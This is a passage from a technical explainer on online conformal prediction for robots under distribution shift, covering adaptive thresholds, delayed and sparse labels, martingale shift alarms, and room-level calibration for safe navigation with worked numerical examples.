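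Engineers can shorten these runs by capping the working rate at 0.1. The cap can only widen the intervals, so misses still can't exceed a tenth of the steps by more than 11. This limit now applies counting from any frame, not just the first, and the longest possible run of misses falls to 12 frames, or 1.2 seconds. In easy conditions, the intervals are wider than a 90% target requires, but that seems acceptable when the robot is near people.

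### Reacting faster

A larger γ lets the robot react faster but makes its intervals less stable. At night the warehouse robot needs a working rate between about 0.01 and 0.02, so with γ = 0.01, two misses close together can make the interval infinite. With γ = 0.001 the interval changes more smoothly, but the robot may make up to 101 excess misses, compared with up to 11 at γ = 0.01.

*Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (Gibbs and Candès, 2022) presents DtACI, a method that runs several copies of the update with different step sizes γ and gives more weight to the copies that have recently done best. This avoids having to choose a single step size.

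Conformal PID control, the method of Angelopoulos and colleagues, takes its name from the proportional-integral-derivative controllers that hold, say, an oven at a set temperature. Its simplest part, quantile tracking, moves the threshold q itself:

qₜ₊₁ = qₜ + η(errₜ − α).

If η is 1 centimetre, a miss adds 0.9 centimetres to the margin and a hit removes 0.1. The margin never jumps to infinity, and if no error exceeds b, the average miss rate over T steps is within (b + η)/(ηT) of the target. But if the errors suddenly rise from 12 to 40 centimetres, the robot misses 32 times before the margin is wide enough. Angelopoulos and colleagues usually set η to a tenth of the largest recent score, which would reduce this to 8 misses.

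The second part, error integration, adds a correction that depends on the running total of excess misses and becomes very large when that total passes a limit. This gives correct long-run coverage even when the errors have no upper bound. The third part, scorecasting, uses another model to predict the next score. With it, a robot that passes the same sunlit loading gate on every round could widen its margin before it reaches the glare.

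In a test on forecasts of weekly COVID-19 deaths in California, the official intervals missed 8 times in a 10-week stretch. The PID version, whose second model was trained on errors from other states, missed 3 times, so its coverage in those weeks was 70%, still below the 80% target. Angelopoulos and colleagues expect large gains only where the original forecaster's errors follow a pattern.

Old errors also slow adaptation because they come from an earlier model or earlier conditions. Jun and Ohn (2026), in *Online Conformal Inference with Retrospective Adjustment for Faster Adaptation to Distribution Shift*, refit the model as data arrive and recompute all the past errors in the window with the latest fit. Their intervals were up to about 30% narrower than those of existing online methods. The shortcut that makes this recomputation practical works only for linear smoothers, whose predictions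 are weighted sums of past observed outcomes, so it does not extend to an ordinary deep object detector.

Sometimes the robot knows exactly when conditions change, for instance when it drives through the door of a cold store. Li (2026), in *Announced Breaks Separate Conformal Reliability from Frequency Calibration*, studies such changes in time series and separates the aim of covering the next value with 90% probability from the aim of missing 10% of values over a finished period. A robot needs the first, for which Li discards all errors from before the change and recomputes the quantile from the new ones. In simulations with a large change, coverage at the 50th forecast differed from 90% by an average of 3.5 percentage points, compared with 5.2 for the best of five adaptive methods. Most real changes in Li's data were smaller, and after central bank decisions this method did worse than all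 five.

### Regions that change shape

A shift can change the direction of the errors as well as their size. A steady wind pushes a drone's errors to one side, but a method that adapts only the threshold has to enlarge a circular region in every direction to cover them. *AdaptNC* (Tumu, Singh and Mangharam, 2026) also adapts the nonconformity score. Every 20 or 100 steps, depending on the task, it estimates where the densest 90% of recent errors lie and fits a convex shape around them.

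When the score changes, a working rate that suited the old shape may be badly wrong for the new one. AdaptNC therefore reruns the threshold update on recent observations as if the new shape had already been in use.

Tumu and colleagues tested the method in three simulated tasks, with 50 random seeds and 6,000 steps per run. A robot located itself using wireless signals whose behaviour changed over time, eight agents moved through a shared space while gradually changing how they interacted, and a multirotor drone flew while its actuators degraded. The table shows coverage against a target of 90%, with the average area of the region in square metres in brackets.

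| Method | Indoor robot | Eight agents | Drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold | 97.1% (98.9) | 3.0% (0.71) | 60.1% (0.21) |
| DtACI | 92.2% (43.1) | 80.0% (52.7) | 87.4% (0.44) |
| AdaptNC without replay | 94.8% (38.6) | 87.9% (73.5) | 80.1% (0.07) |
| AdaptNC | 90.6% (27.8) | 91.6% (43.6) | 92.5% (0.04) |

The fixed threshold failed almost completely when the agents changed their behaviour. AdaptNC met the target in all three tasks, and its regions for the drone were about a tenth the area of DtACI's. A shape that Tumu and colleagues optimised once and did not update covered only 0.7% of the drone's positions, so a closely fitted region can be dangerous unless it keeps adapting.

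DtACI achieved 80% coverage. The original update with γ = 0.01, starting at 0.1, could not have missed more than 10.2% of 6,000 steps, though it might have needed infinite regions to stay within that limit. Tumu and colleagues explain that DtACI reaches its long-run target when the shifts become smaller over time. Their own guarantee requires the average effect of changes to the score to shrink toward zero. A robot whose surroundings keep changing may never meet either condition.

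Updating the threshold took less than 0.1 milliseconds. Fitting a new shape took about 100 milliseconds, which is all the time between frames at 10 frames per second, so the robot can't refit the shape at every step.

### Giving the threshold to the policy

A growing threshold is a sign that the robot's predictions are getting worse, and the robot can respond by driving more carefully. In *Conformal Policy Learning for Sensorimotor Control Under Distribution Shifts*, the policy receives the threshold as an input. The guarantee relies on the robot being "eventually safe", meaning that once the threshold is high enough, its behaviour brings the miss rate below α. Slowing down might lower the miss rate by making the scene easier to perceive.

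The main test simulated a four-lane motorway with 50 other cars. A network predicted how close the nearest car would be three steps later, and quantile tracking added a margin to the prediction. When the prediction plus the margin passed a danger level, the car switched from a fast policy to a cautious one. All the networks had trained at speeds of 20 to 30 metres per second, but the test allowed speeds up to 40. Runs lasted an average of 19.4 seconds out of a possible 40 with the fast policy alone, and 37.8 seconds with the switching policy.

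Much of that gain came from driving slowly. The switching car averaged 23.9 metres per second against 35.1 for the fast policy, and the simulator's minimum was 20. In a fairer comparison, with the switching level set so that the car survived equally long under each method, the conformal version drove faster than versions that used an ensemble or other common uncertainty estimates.

Letting a network learn how to use the threshold worked less well. A learned policy lasted 25.0 seconds with the threshold as an input and 19.4 seconds without it. When the test allowed speeds up to 50 metres per second, both lasted about 20 seconds, probably because thresholds were small throughout training and the policy never learned how to respond to a large one. A hand-written rule doesn't have this problem, but someone has to choose the danger level.

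In another test, a real four-legged robot used the switching rule while following a path with a tracking camera. It slowed down when the camera seemed likely to lose track of the robot's position. The robot usually ended closer to its starting point than without the margin, and took slightly longer. It ran each path only three times under each condition, but coverage over the plotted runs was above the 80% target.

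### Answers that arrive late

All these methods need true answers, and a robot may have to wait for them. If it predicts where a pedestrian will be in three seconds, it can't check the prediction until then. At 10 frames per second, the robot makes 30 predictions after a sudden change before the first correction.

El Halabi and Brandt show that a delay of τ steps splits the update into τ separate, interleaved sequences. With τ = 30, the result of step 1 affects steps 31, 61 and so on, while the result of step 2 affects steps 32, 62 and so on. Each sequence has its own working rate and its own allowance of excess misses, so the bound grows from 91/T to 30 × 91/T. The robot therefore needs more than eight hours, instead of 17 minutes, to guarantee an average within 0.009 of the target.

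How much a delay matters depends on how long conditions last. Three seconds is short compared with a foggy morning, but a patch of glare may be gone before the margin widens. In El Halabi and Brandt's simulations, the ratio of the delay to the pattern's duration explained performance well when successive errors resembled each other, but less well when only their spread changed.

The robot must also store each prediction until it can check it against the outcome. *Capacity-Constrained Delayed Feedback for Online Conformal Risk Control* (2026) studies systems that can track only a limited number of pending predictions. If feedback can arrive up to 30 steps late, the robot needs room for 31 pending predictions, and making predictions for a crowd of pedestrians multiplies that number.

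### Answers from the robot's own camera

A more serious difficulty than delay is that the robot usually checks a pedestrian's predicted position against a later estimate from the same camera and detector. Suppose the camera mount slips, and every person appears 30 centimetres too far to the left. The prediction and the later estimate are both off by 30 centimetres, so the shift cancels when the robot compares them, leaving only the error in predicting how the person would walk. The robot may record 90% coverage with a 20-centimetre margin while the person's true position is often outside that margin. The bound on average coverage still holds, but it only covers how often the prediction agrees with the later estimate.

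The four-legged robot has a version of this problem because its labels were the camera module's own reports that it had lost track of its position. If the module drifted without reporting an error, the update would not count a miss.

Objects that the detector never finds are a worse problem, because they produce neither a prediction nor a later observation, so the working rate doesn't change. As with the box margins, the 90% coverage applies only to pedestrians that the detector finds. If the detector finds a person only at close range, the robot could count the earlier frames as misses, but it can't do this for people it never detects.

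Even among detected objects, the ones the robot can check are not a representative sample. It can't check its distance estimate for a pedestrian who has walked behind a shelf, and a cautious robot keeps away from the objects whose distance it is least sure of, so it gets fewer chances to check those. The checks therefore come mostly from easy cases, and a threshold based on them is too low for hard ones.

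An independent source of truth avoids the shared errors. A legged robot discovers the shape of the ground by stepping on it, as *Conformal Policy Learning for Sensorimotor Control Under Distribution Shifts* mentions, and a warehouse robot could compare its camera's distances with a laser scanner's. But if the laser is always available and more accurate, the robot should probably use it in the first place.

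### Asking an expert now and then

*Hedging predictions in machine learning* points out that a predictor serves no purpose if a teacher labels every object. The practical case is one in which a person labels only some of them.

Zhao, Simmons and colleagues (2024), in *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning*, adapt quantile tracking to this case. If a label arrives at step t with probability pₜ, the update is

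qₜ₊₁ = qₜ + (γ/pₜ)(errₜ − α) when there is a label, and qₜ₊₁ = qₜ when there is none.

Dividing by pₜ gives each label extra weight to make up for the labels that didn't arrive. With γ = 1 centimetre and labels on a tenth of the frames, a miss on a labelled frame adds 9 centimetres to the margin and a hit removes 1. If γ and the label probability p are constant and errors lie between 0 and B, the average miss rate over T frames is within (B/γ + 1/p)/T of the target. For B = 1 metre, this bound is 110/T, compared with 101/T when every frame has a label.

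Losing nine-tenths of the labels can matter more than Zhao and colleagues' bound implies. They state the bound for every run, but their proof averages over when the labels arrive. In a single run, the misses may happen to fall on unlabelled frames, and if no label arrives at all, the threshold never moves. With a tenth of the frames labelled and a miss rate near 10%, this chance variation alone typically moves the average miss rate over 10,000 steps by about one percentage point.

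The robot must also know pₜ, and for a given input, the chance of receiving a label must not depend on whether the prediction set contains the true label. The margin would be too wide if an expert stepped in mainly when the robot was about to make a mistake, and too narrow if pedestrians disappeared when they were hardest to predict.

Zhao and colleagues built the update into ConformalDAgger, a method for robots that learn by imitating a person. The "true answer" is the action the expert would take, and the robot asks for help when the interval around its own action becomes wide. In simulation, a robot arm learned to carry a cup to a goal, and the expert later switched to a different goal. During the episode with the switch, the share of steps with expert input rose from about 20% to about 60% with ConformalDAgger. It stayed near 30% with another method, in which the robot asks for help when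 an ensemble of policies disagrees. The miss rate peaked at 0.4 and settled at 0.2 with ConformalDAgger, compared with a peak of 1.0 and a final level of 0.4 with the ensemble.

A settled miss rate of 0.2 is still twice the target of 0.1 that Zhao and colleagues used in their hardware test. Each episode began with a fresh threshold and lasted at most 200 steps, far too few for the long-run bound to be very informative, and they acknowledge that real deployments are finite. When they changed the robot's starting position instead of the expert's goal, ConformalDAgger did about as well as the ensemble. Its advantage was in detecting changes in the expert, which disagreement within the ensemble could not reveal.

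ConformalDAgger was also tested on a real seven-joint arm that wiped a marker line off a whiteboard. The expert first wiped in a straight line and later in a zigzag. The arm asked for much more help after the change, and once retrained, it produced a clearer zigzag than arms trained with the ensemble method. It asked far less often when the expert kept to the straight line.

A variant in *Mirror Online Conformal Prediction with Intermittent Feedback* (Wang, Zecchin and Simeone, 2025) lets engineers build in prior knowledge about the threshold while keeping long-run coverage. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (Skalse, Pona and colleagues, 2026) considers a harder case, in which the system can either act on a prediction set or ask for the label, but not both, so it never finds out whether a set it acted on was right. Asking at random moments is enough to keep the expected coverage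 close to the target. Over T steps, the system asks for a fraction T^(−1/3) of the labels, which is 1% for a million frames. At 10 frames per second, that is 10,000 requests in 28 hours, or about one every ten seconds, and the robot has to hand over the decision each time. The guarantee also assumes that the robot's actions do not influence later data, so it does not apply when a pedestrian steps aside because the robot is coming.

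## How can a robot tell that its guarantee no longer holds?

Online updates adjust the threshold, but they don't signal that something is wrong. Engineers need an alarm to know when to stop the robot or retrain its network. A change in the inputs or a rise in the error rate can trigger the alarm, and either can happen without the other.

In *WATCH*, Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025) give an example in which the inputs changed but coverage did not fall. They drew 3,000 test cases from a medical survey and changed the mix of people after the 500th. Coverage rose above its 90% target, yet a standard test for exchangeability raised an alarm.

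Coverage can also fail while the camera images stay the same. Suppose the warehouse buys pallets that look the same as the old ones but are 10% smaller, and the network judges distance by apparent size. The robot stops when it estimates that a pallet is 2 metres away. Its camera records the same images there as before, but the true distance is now 1.8 metres, which is always outside the 12-centimetre margin around the estimate.

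### Betting against exchangeability

The standard test starts from the conformal p-value of each new score. This is the share of all n + 1 scores (the n calibration scores and the new one) that are at least as large as the new score, with ties broken at random. If the new score is the fifth largest of 100, its p-value is about 0.05. A prediction set contains the answers whose p-values exceed α, so it misses the true answer when that answer's p-value is α or less.

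If the data are exchangeable, the p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that successive p-values are independent if each new score is added to the earlier ones before the next comparison. A long series of small p-values is therefore evidence of a shift.

A conformal test martingale measures this evidence as the wealth of an imaginary bettor, who starts with 1. Before each p-value appears, the bettor chooses a non-negative function h whose average over the interval from 0 to 1 is 1. The wealth is then multiplied by h(p). Prinster and colleagues use

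h(p) = 1 + ε(p − 0.5),

where ε is −1 for a bet on small p-values, 1 for a bet on large ones and 0 for no bet. The table follows a bettor who chooses ε = −1 five times.

| p-value | Factor | Wealth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.45 | 1.45 |
| 0.20 | 1.30 | 1.89 |
| 0.10 | 1.40 | 2.64 |
| 0.60 | 0.90 | 2.38 |
| 0.02 | 1.48 | 3.52 |

While the data are exchangeable, the game is fair, so the expected wealth stays at 1. Ville's inequality then limits the chance that the wealth *ever* reaches c to 1/c. This is because a bettor who stops on reaching c still has an expected wealth of at most 1, and that expected wealth is at least c times the chance of reaching c. If the alarm sounds when the wealth reaches 100, the chance of ever getting a false alarm is at most 1%. This betting function multiplies the wealth by at most 1.5 per p-value, so reaching 100 takes at least 12 p-values.

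The bettor may use only earlier p-values, not the raw data, to choose a bet. *Betting on Moments* (2026) explains that if a wealth process had to be fair to someone who saw all the data, it could never change under exchangeability, so it could never provide evidence against it.

When there is no shift, betting on small p-values at every step typically shrinks the wealth by about 4% per step, to roughly 0.01 after 100 steps. A shift that starts then takes about twice as long to detect. Prinster and colleagues therefore spread the wealth over all three values of ε and keep moving some of it between them. They also use the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure, which in effect starts a new bettor at every step and adds up their wealth. It reacts faster, but it guarantees only that the average time to a false alarm is at least c steps. At 10 frames per second, c = 20,000 allows one false alarm every 33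 minutes on average.

### Ignoring harmless shifts

Prinster and colleagues weight the scores by the density ratio before computing each p-value, to avoid alarms like the one on the survey data. A separate martingale monitors only the inputs, so it needs no labels. It uses each input's distance from its nearest neighbour. When this second martingale's wealth passes a set level, the main martingale starts to use weights.

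If only the input martingale grows large, the inputs have changed in a way the weights can correct. If both martingales grow large, the change is too extreme for the weights. If only the main martingale grows large, the relation between inputs and answers has probably changed, as with the smaller pallets, though the robot needs true distances to detect this.

The weighted martingale raised no alarm on the survey data. On CIFAR-10 photographs, the standard martingale raised an alarm when fewer than half the images were slightly brightened, but the weighted one did not. Both raised an alarm when 70% of the images were extremely brightened.

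Prinster and colleagues also changed the relation between inputs and answers in three datasets of numerical records. The weighted martingale raised an alarm after 116, 190 and 173 cases on average, while an earlier method that tests the miss rate took 537, 603 and 803. Both had a false-alarm limit of 1%. One likely reason for the difference is that ranks change as soon as errors grow, even if the errors haven't yet crossed the threshold. An alarm may mean only that the estimated weights are wrong, because the false-alarm limit assumes they are right.

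### Betting on the miss rate

Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, monitor the loss itself. The loss must lie between 0 and 1, and the true answer must arrive after each decision, which many robots cannot arrange. The method assumes nothing about the kind of shift. Each new loss multiplies the wealth by

1 + λ(loss − α),

where the bettor chooses λ from past losses, between 0 and 1/α. With α = 0.1 and λ = 2, a miss multiplies the wealth by 2.8 and a hit by 0.8. If 10% of the intervals miss, the average factor is 1. At the night-time miss rate of 55%, the wealth reaches 100 after about 10 checked answers.

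A smaller rise takes much longer to detect. If the miss rate goes from 10% to 15%, a bettor with λ = 2 loses money in the long run, and even the best constant λ, 0.56, needs about 380 answers to detect the rise. Timans and colleagues therefore adjust λ to the mean and variance of recent losses, and bet nothing while the mean is at or below α.

Tests of the method used α = 0.1 and an alarm at a wealth of 10. In one dataset, a classifier trained on satellite images up to 2012 was tested on later ones as land use changed. The alarm came an average of 239 steps after the true miss rate had passed its limit. Comparing a running average with the limit took only 137 steps, but gave too many false alarms at 3% of the thresholds tested.

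In data on wear in ships' gas turbines, the average delay before the alarm was 394 steps when the bettor used only the last 50 losses and 1,416 when it used the whole history, because old successes kept the mean loss low. With satellite images, checking ten per step instead of one cut the delay from 239 steps to 81 but increased the number of labels required from 239 to 810. The monitor collects its first 100 labels without testing them, so it cannot raise an alarm before then, even if the robot is unsafe from the moment it is switched on.

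### Alarms caused by correlated data

The method of Timans and colleagues does not require independent errors, but its false-alarm bound requires more than an average miss rate of 10%. The expected loss must be at most α at every step, *given everything that came before*. If misses come in runs, one miss makes another more likely, and the condition fails even when the long-run miss rate is 10%. With λ = 2, five misses in a row are enough to raise the wealth from 1 to 172.

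Conformal test martingales have a similar problem when consecutive forecasts share true values. *The Premise Is the Problem* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied forecasters that predict the next 96 values of a time series at every step, so consecutive forecasts share 95 of their 96 true values. In a simulation in which nothing changed, the martingale should have raised a false alarm in at most 3 of 60 runs on average. It raised one in 2 or 3 runs when the forecasts shared no true values, and in 58 or 59 when they did.

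If a robot predicts a pedestrian's path over the next 30 frames at every frame, its forecasts overlap in the same way. In the simulation, using only every 96th forecast restored the guarantee for a forecaster that was already correct. The equivalent for the robot would be one check every three seconds, so ten checks would take half a minute.

Recalibration can also hide a shift from the monitor. Han and colleagues found that an online correction adapted to a lasting change within 96 steps, after which its errors looked normal again, while the errors of the original, frozen model stayed high. If a robot adjusts its own threshold, engineers should therefore monitor the frozen model's scores as well as the misses that remain after adjustment.

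### Alarms without true answers

A robot can test whether its images have changed using the images alone. Luo, Sinha and colleagues (2022), in *Online Distribution Shift Detection via Recency Prediction*, train a small network to tell which of two images is more recent. If the images are exchangeable, the network is right half the time on average, however well it is trained. The test tracks evidence of a shift as "wealth", which starts at 1. Each correct guess multiplies the wealth by 1.46 and each wrong one by 0.54, so reaching an alarm threshold of 100 takes at least 13 guesses. Luo and colleagues use only one image from each run because frames from the same run resemble each other.

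In a simulation, an aircraft taxied using a camera as day turned to night. The new method raised an alarm after an average of 14.5 evening runs, close to the minimum. A conformal martingale took 161 and missed the shift in 34 of 100 trials. With no shift, the new method gave 2 false alarms in 300 trials. In a hardware test, a floating robot repeatedly approached a docking target while researchers covered more of the target with white strips. The alarm came on run 21, and the robot first failed to dock on run 30.

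*Diagnostic Runtime Monitoring with Martingales* (Hindy, Luo and colleagues, 2024) uses separate monitors for the images and the system's outputs to identify the cause of a distribution shift. Camera noise should change only the images, while a new airport should change both. In simulation, the alarms came after an average of 15 runs for noise and 22 for a new airport, and the pattern of alarms always matched the true cause. Noise strong enough to change the network's outputs could be mistaken for a new airport, though.

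None of these alarms shows whether errors have become more common. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) proposes estimating this with a second model, trained on labelled data to predict the size of the main model's error from the input. Suppose the second model flags 8% of the calibration images as likely to have a large error, including 1.5% of all the images that it flags wrongly. If it later flags 20% of new images, at least 18.5% of them must have large errors, provided that false flags have not become more common. The actual test also allows for sampling error.

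The error model can be fairly crude, since it only has to separate large errors from small ones. In tests on four datasets with artificial shifts, the method detected 83% of the harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. On US census data, with natural differences between states and years, only 2% of its alarms were false, but it detected only 48% of the harmful shifts. The assumption about false flags protects against false alarms but does not ensure detection. If fog caused large errors that the error model did not flag, the method would not raise an alarm.

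### What images alone cannot reveal

No alarm that works without labels can reliably detect the smaller pallets, because they look the same as the old ones in images. Images alone could not correct the calibration in the two identical-looking warehouses for the same reason. An alarm with a 1% chance of going off falsely with the old pallets also has a 1% chance of detecting the new ones.

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) proves that unlabelled data can reveal an arbitrary classifier's accuracy only if assumptions about the shift determine how inputs and answers are now related. More images do not help because, as *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) explains, they give a better description of the inputs but no information about which answers belong to them. Covariate shift is one assumption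 that makes label-free guarantees possible, but the images cannot confirm that it holds.

A small number of labels from the new conditions can replace such an assumption. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (Zhou, Fathony and colleagues, 2026) uses part of a labelled sample to train an audit model, which predicts whether the original classifier's top label is right, and uses the rest to set the threshold. For example, a classifier with only two labels, "pallet" and "person", might give "pallet" a probability of 0.97. If the audit model gives that label a 60% chance of being right, the method changes the probabilities to 0.6 for "pallet" and 0.4 for "person", which makes the prediction set much more likely to include "person".

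Overall coverage is guaranteed even if the audit model is poor, as long as the labelled sample is exchangeable with the images that follow. Another version uses the audit model's output to define groups and guarantees coverage within each. Neither version can warn the robot that its guarantee has failed, because engineers must first collect labels under the new conditions, and the next shift can invalidate the guarantee again.

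### Stopping in time

An alarm prevents a collision only if it comes while the robot can still stop. Suppose the robot travels at 1.5 metres per second, brakes at 1 metre per second squared, and has an obstacle 4.5 metres ahead. It needs 1.1 metres to stop, so it must start braking within 2.25 seconds, or 22 frames. It can collect ten checked answers in that time if it can check every frame immediately, but not if it must wait three seconds to check each prediction. In either case, it cannot collect the 380 answers needed to detect a miss rate of 15%. At 0.5 metres per second, the robot would have almost 9 seconds before it had to brake.

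A stricter limit on false alarms lengthens the detection delay only moderately. Raising the alarm level from 100 to 10,000 roughly doubles it. No method can guarantee a maximum delay for every shift, because some shifts are too small to detect quickly. Luo and colleagues say their alarm is meant to guide decisions between runs, not to trigger an emergency stop during one. It suits gradual changes or large fleets, since 50 robots can complete 50 runs in the time one robot takes to complete one.

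Sometimes the engineers know the date of a change, so the robot can slow down without waiting for an alarm. Ignoring such a date can greatly reduce coverage. Li reports that after Australia's electricity market changed its settlement rules on an announced date, a fixed 90% interval covered only 51.5% of the next 400 days.

A robot can respond to sudden trouble by slowing down or stopping as soon as a single prediction set signals a problem, such as an interval wider than the free space ahead, a label set that includes "person" or an empty set. This works when the network's output shows uncertainty, but a confident error produces a small set and no reaction. Where engineers have labels from current conditions, a low score from an audit model could be an additional trigger.

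The robot's response to an alarm should also do little harm when the alarm is false. Han and colleagues tested automatic responses that reset or boosted the online correction, and some of them acted too often on clean data or made the forecasts worse. Slowing down is usually safer than discarding the calibration scores, but it changes what the camera sees, so the monitor may then detect a shift that the robot itself caused.

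## Does a perception guarantee survive once the robot plans with it?

Alarms and online updates respond to a shift after it has begun. Closed-loop shift is more predictable because the robot's own planner causes it, so engineers can prepare for it before the robot moves.

Dixit, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Perceive With Confidence*, explain why recording the calibration images while the robot drives itself, rather than while an engineer steers, is not enough to preserve the guarantee. Suppose the warehouse robot first drives without any margin and passes close to the pallets, and the engineers use its images to compute a 12-centimetre margin. With the margin in place, the planner takes wider turns, and the camera sees the pallets from positions that were rare in the calibration images, so the margin was calibrated for a policy that the robot no longer follows. Recalibrating on the new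 images gives a new margin, which changes the route again.

Dixit and colleagues avoid this circle by choosing a margin that works from everywhere the robot might go, so the route no longer matters.

### One score for a whole room

Each of their calibration examples is a whole environment, such as a furnished room. In each room, they run the detector from the same fixed set of sampled positions that the planner later uses to build its paths. The room's nonconformity score is the smallest q such that, from *every* sampled position, the predicted boxes, enlarged by q on each side, together contain all the visible obstacles. If 5 centimetres is enough from 1,999 positions but the last one requires 70, the room's score is 70 centimetres.

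The threshold is the usual quantile of the room scores. In a new room from the same distribution, the enlarged boxes contain the visible obstacles from all the sampled positions at once with probability at least 1 − α. The planner can choose any route through those positions without affecting this probability.

Missed objects also count in the calibration, as they did when Andéol and colleagues calibrated by image. If the detector overlooks a chair, nearby boxes must grow until they cover it. The map always uses the 15 most likely boxes, so there are always boxes to enlarge.

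Dixit and colleagues also want the guarantee to hold for 99% of calibration sets, not just on average. With 400 rooms and α = 0.15, the exact binomial calculation puts the threshold at roughly the 357th smallest score instead of the 341st, which raises average coverage to about 89%.

### Combining views safely

A margin sized for the worst view can block most of a room. To recover some of the space, the robot keeps a map that divides the floor into free, occupied and unknown areas. After each new view, a spot stays occupied only if it also lies inside the new enlarged boxes. If the boxes from the door view cover 2 to 5 metres along a wall, and those from the side view cover 4 to 7 metres, the obstacle must be between 4 and 5 metres.

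This filter never turns free space back into occupied space, so if one view wrongly marks an obstacle as free, the error is permanent. A guarantee about single images would therefore be too weak. If each view were right with probability 85% and the errors were independent, all 20 views in a set of 20 would be right only 4% of the time. The room guarantee avoids this problem because it covers all the views together.

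The safety proof then takes three steps.

1. In at least 1 − α of new rooms, the enlarged boxes contain every visible obstacle from every sampled position.
2. In such a room, the intersection of the boxes contains those obstacles too, so none of them overlaps the free area. Space hidden behind an obstacle stays unknown.
3. A safe planner keeps the robot in the free area and out of any state from which it could no longer avoid a collision, such as moving too fast to stop in time.

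The robot therefore collides in at most a fraction α of rooms. This bound holds for any planner that meets the third condition, and engineers can change the planner later without recalibrating, as long as the new one uses the same positions.

### Chairs in a simulated room and a real one

Dixit and colleagues calibrated a pretrained detector, 3DETR, on 400 simulated rooms. Each measured 8 by 8 metres and contained one to five chairs modelled on real furniture. At α = 0.15, their method, which calibrates for the worst view in each room, required a margin of 0.75 metres. A version that limits the miss rate averaged over rooms and positions required only 0.05 metres. Most views of a chair are easy, so a small margin is enough for 85% of them, but a robot crossing a room needs a margin that is large enough for every view along its route.

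In 100 new simulated rooms, a four-legged robot using the worst-view margin never collided. With the averaged margin, the area it treated as free overlapped a chair in 54% of trials, and it collided in 14%. When Dixit and colleagues made the planner weight the remaining distance to the goal ten times as heavily, overlaps rose to 64% of trials, but collisions fell to 2%. Collisions also depend on whether the route crosses the floor wrongly marked as free. With the worst-view margin, overlaps occurred in 0% of trials under the original weighting and 2% under the heavier one.

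*Percieve With Confidence* (Mei, Dixit and colleagues, 2025; spelled that way on the title page), an extended version, adds a comparison with uncalibrated margins that grow as the detector's confidence falls. With these margins, the free area overlapped a chair in 67% of trials, against 7% with the calibrated margin. As before, confidence-based margins give almost no protection when the detector is confident but wrong. The robot did reach its goal more often with them, in 97% of trials instead of 90%.

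Fine-tuning the detector on some of the rooms can reduce the margin, but it leaves fewer rooms for calibration. With 200 rooms for tuning and 200 for calibration, the margin was 0.64 metres and the robot reached its goal in 94% of trials. With 300 for tuning and 100 for calibration, the margin rose to 0.93 metres and the success rate fell to 76%. With 100 calibration rooms, the 99% confidence requirement raises the threshold to the 94th smallest score, so a few difficult rooms can determine it.

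Dixit and colleagues then tested the simulated calibration on a real robot in 30 layouts of four to eight chairs, none of which the detector had seen before. With the worst-view margin of 0.73 metres, the robot was safe in 90% of trials, against a target of 85%. With the averaged margin of 0.02 metres, the free area overlapped a chair in every trial, and the robot collided in half of them. Thirty trials are too few to confirm the target, since 27 safe trials are compatible with a true safety rate from about 73% to 98%. But the difference in results between the two margins is far too large to be chance.

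Mei and colleagues report a 93.3% reduction in misdetections on the real robot, which corresponds to misdetections remaining in two of 30 trials. Three trials were unsafe, so at least one collision apparently had a cause other than perception, such as the robot straying from its planned path. The perception guarantee doesn't cover such errors, so the planner has to allow for them separately.

They also raised the robot's average speed from 0.4 to 1.5 metres per second. They kept the old margin because the sampled positions were the same, which is reasonable if images taken at the higher speed are as good. In 15 new layouts, the robot collided in 20% of trials with the worst-view margin and 66.7% with the averaged one. The worst-view margin's three collisions exceed the 15% limit, but a robot with a true collision rate of 15% would have at least three in 15 trials about 40% of the time.

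### Following the shape of a chair

Boxes waste space when a chair stands at an angle to the walls. In rooms with randomly rotated chairs, and with more sampled positions, the box margin grew to 1.10 metres, and the robot often got stuck. Mei and colleagues therefore applied the same calibration to NU-MCC, a scene-completion network that estimates the 3D shape of a scene, including hidden parts, from one colour and depth image.

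For each point in space, the network estimates the distance to the nearest surface. The robot treats a point as occupied if this estimate is at most q. Raising q can only enlarge the occupied area, so q can replace the box margin in the room score. The occupied area now follows the chair's outline instead of a rectangle around it.

Mei and colleagues calibrated this version on 300 rooms with 812 sampled positions and tested it in 100 new rooms. The robot had no collisions and reached its goal much more often than with boxes, an improvement given as 46% in the abstract and 40% in the results section. Without calibration, the same network overestimated the free space and the robot hit chairs. Most of the extra room to move came from a better description of the obstacles, with the same α and kind of guarantee.

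### What the room guarantee leaves open

The guarantee holds only if the new room comes from the same distribution as the calibration rooms. In one test, Dixit and colleagues placed a single chair directly between the robot and its goal. They describe their method as still guaranteed in this setup, but rooms arranged this way follow a different distribution from the original rooms, so the guarantee would require calibrating on rooms with the new arrangement.

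A guarantee over rooms also doesn't protect every customer equally. If a company sells the robot to 100 warehouses at α = 0.15, about 15 may have a layout where the detector fails from some position. The robot could fail at the same corner there every day, and its success in other warehouses would not help those customers. For a robot that stays in one building, checking that building may be more useful than a guarantee about buildings in general.

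Each calibration example is a whole environment, which makes examples hard to collect. For 99% confidence, the method needs at least 29 rooms at α = 0.15 and 459 at α = 0.01, even if it uses the largest score as the threshold. Simulated rooms are easier to produce, but a threshold set in simulation carries over to real rooms only if the detector's errors are no larger there. Dixit and colleagues gave the detector depth measurements instead of colour images because depth differs less between simulation and reality. Results from the 30 real layouts support that choice for chairs.

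The guarantee also applies only to the sampled positions, but a robot will often look from somewhere between them. From one of these in-between positions, a chair leg might hide a second chair that is visible from everywhere else. Using fewer samples makes this problem worse and also hampers the planner. With 1,050 sampled states instead of 2,000, the robot reached its goal in only 47% of trials.

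Finally, the obstacles must stand still. If a person walks from one side of an aisle to the other between two views, the boxes from the two views may not overlap. The filter would then mark both places as free, including the one where the person is standing.

### Leaving room for people who move

When people are moving, the planner needs a region around each of their predicted positions. The usual planner is model predictive control, which plans several steps ahead, carries out the first step, and then replans with new observations.

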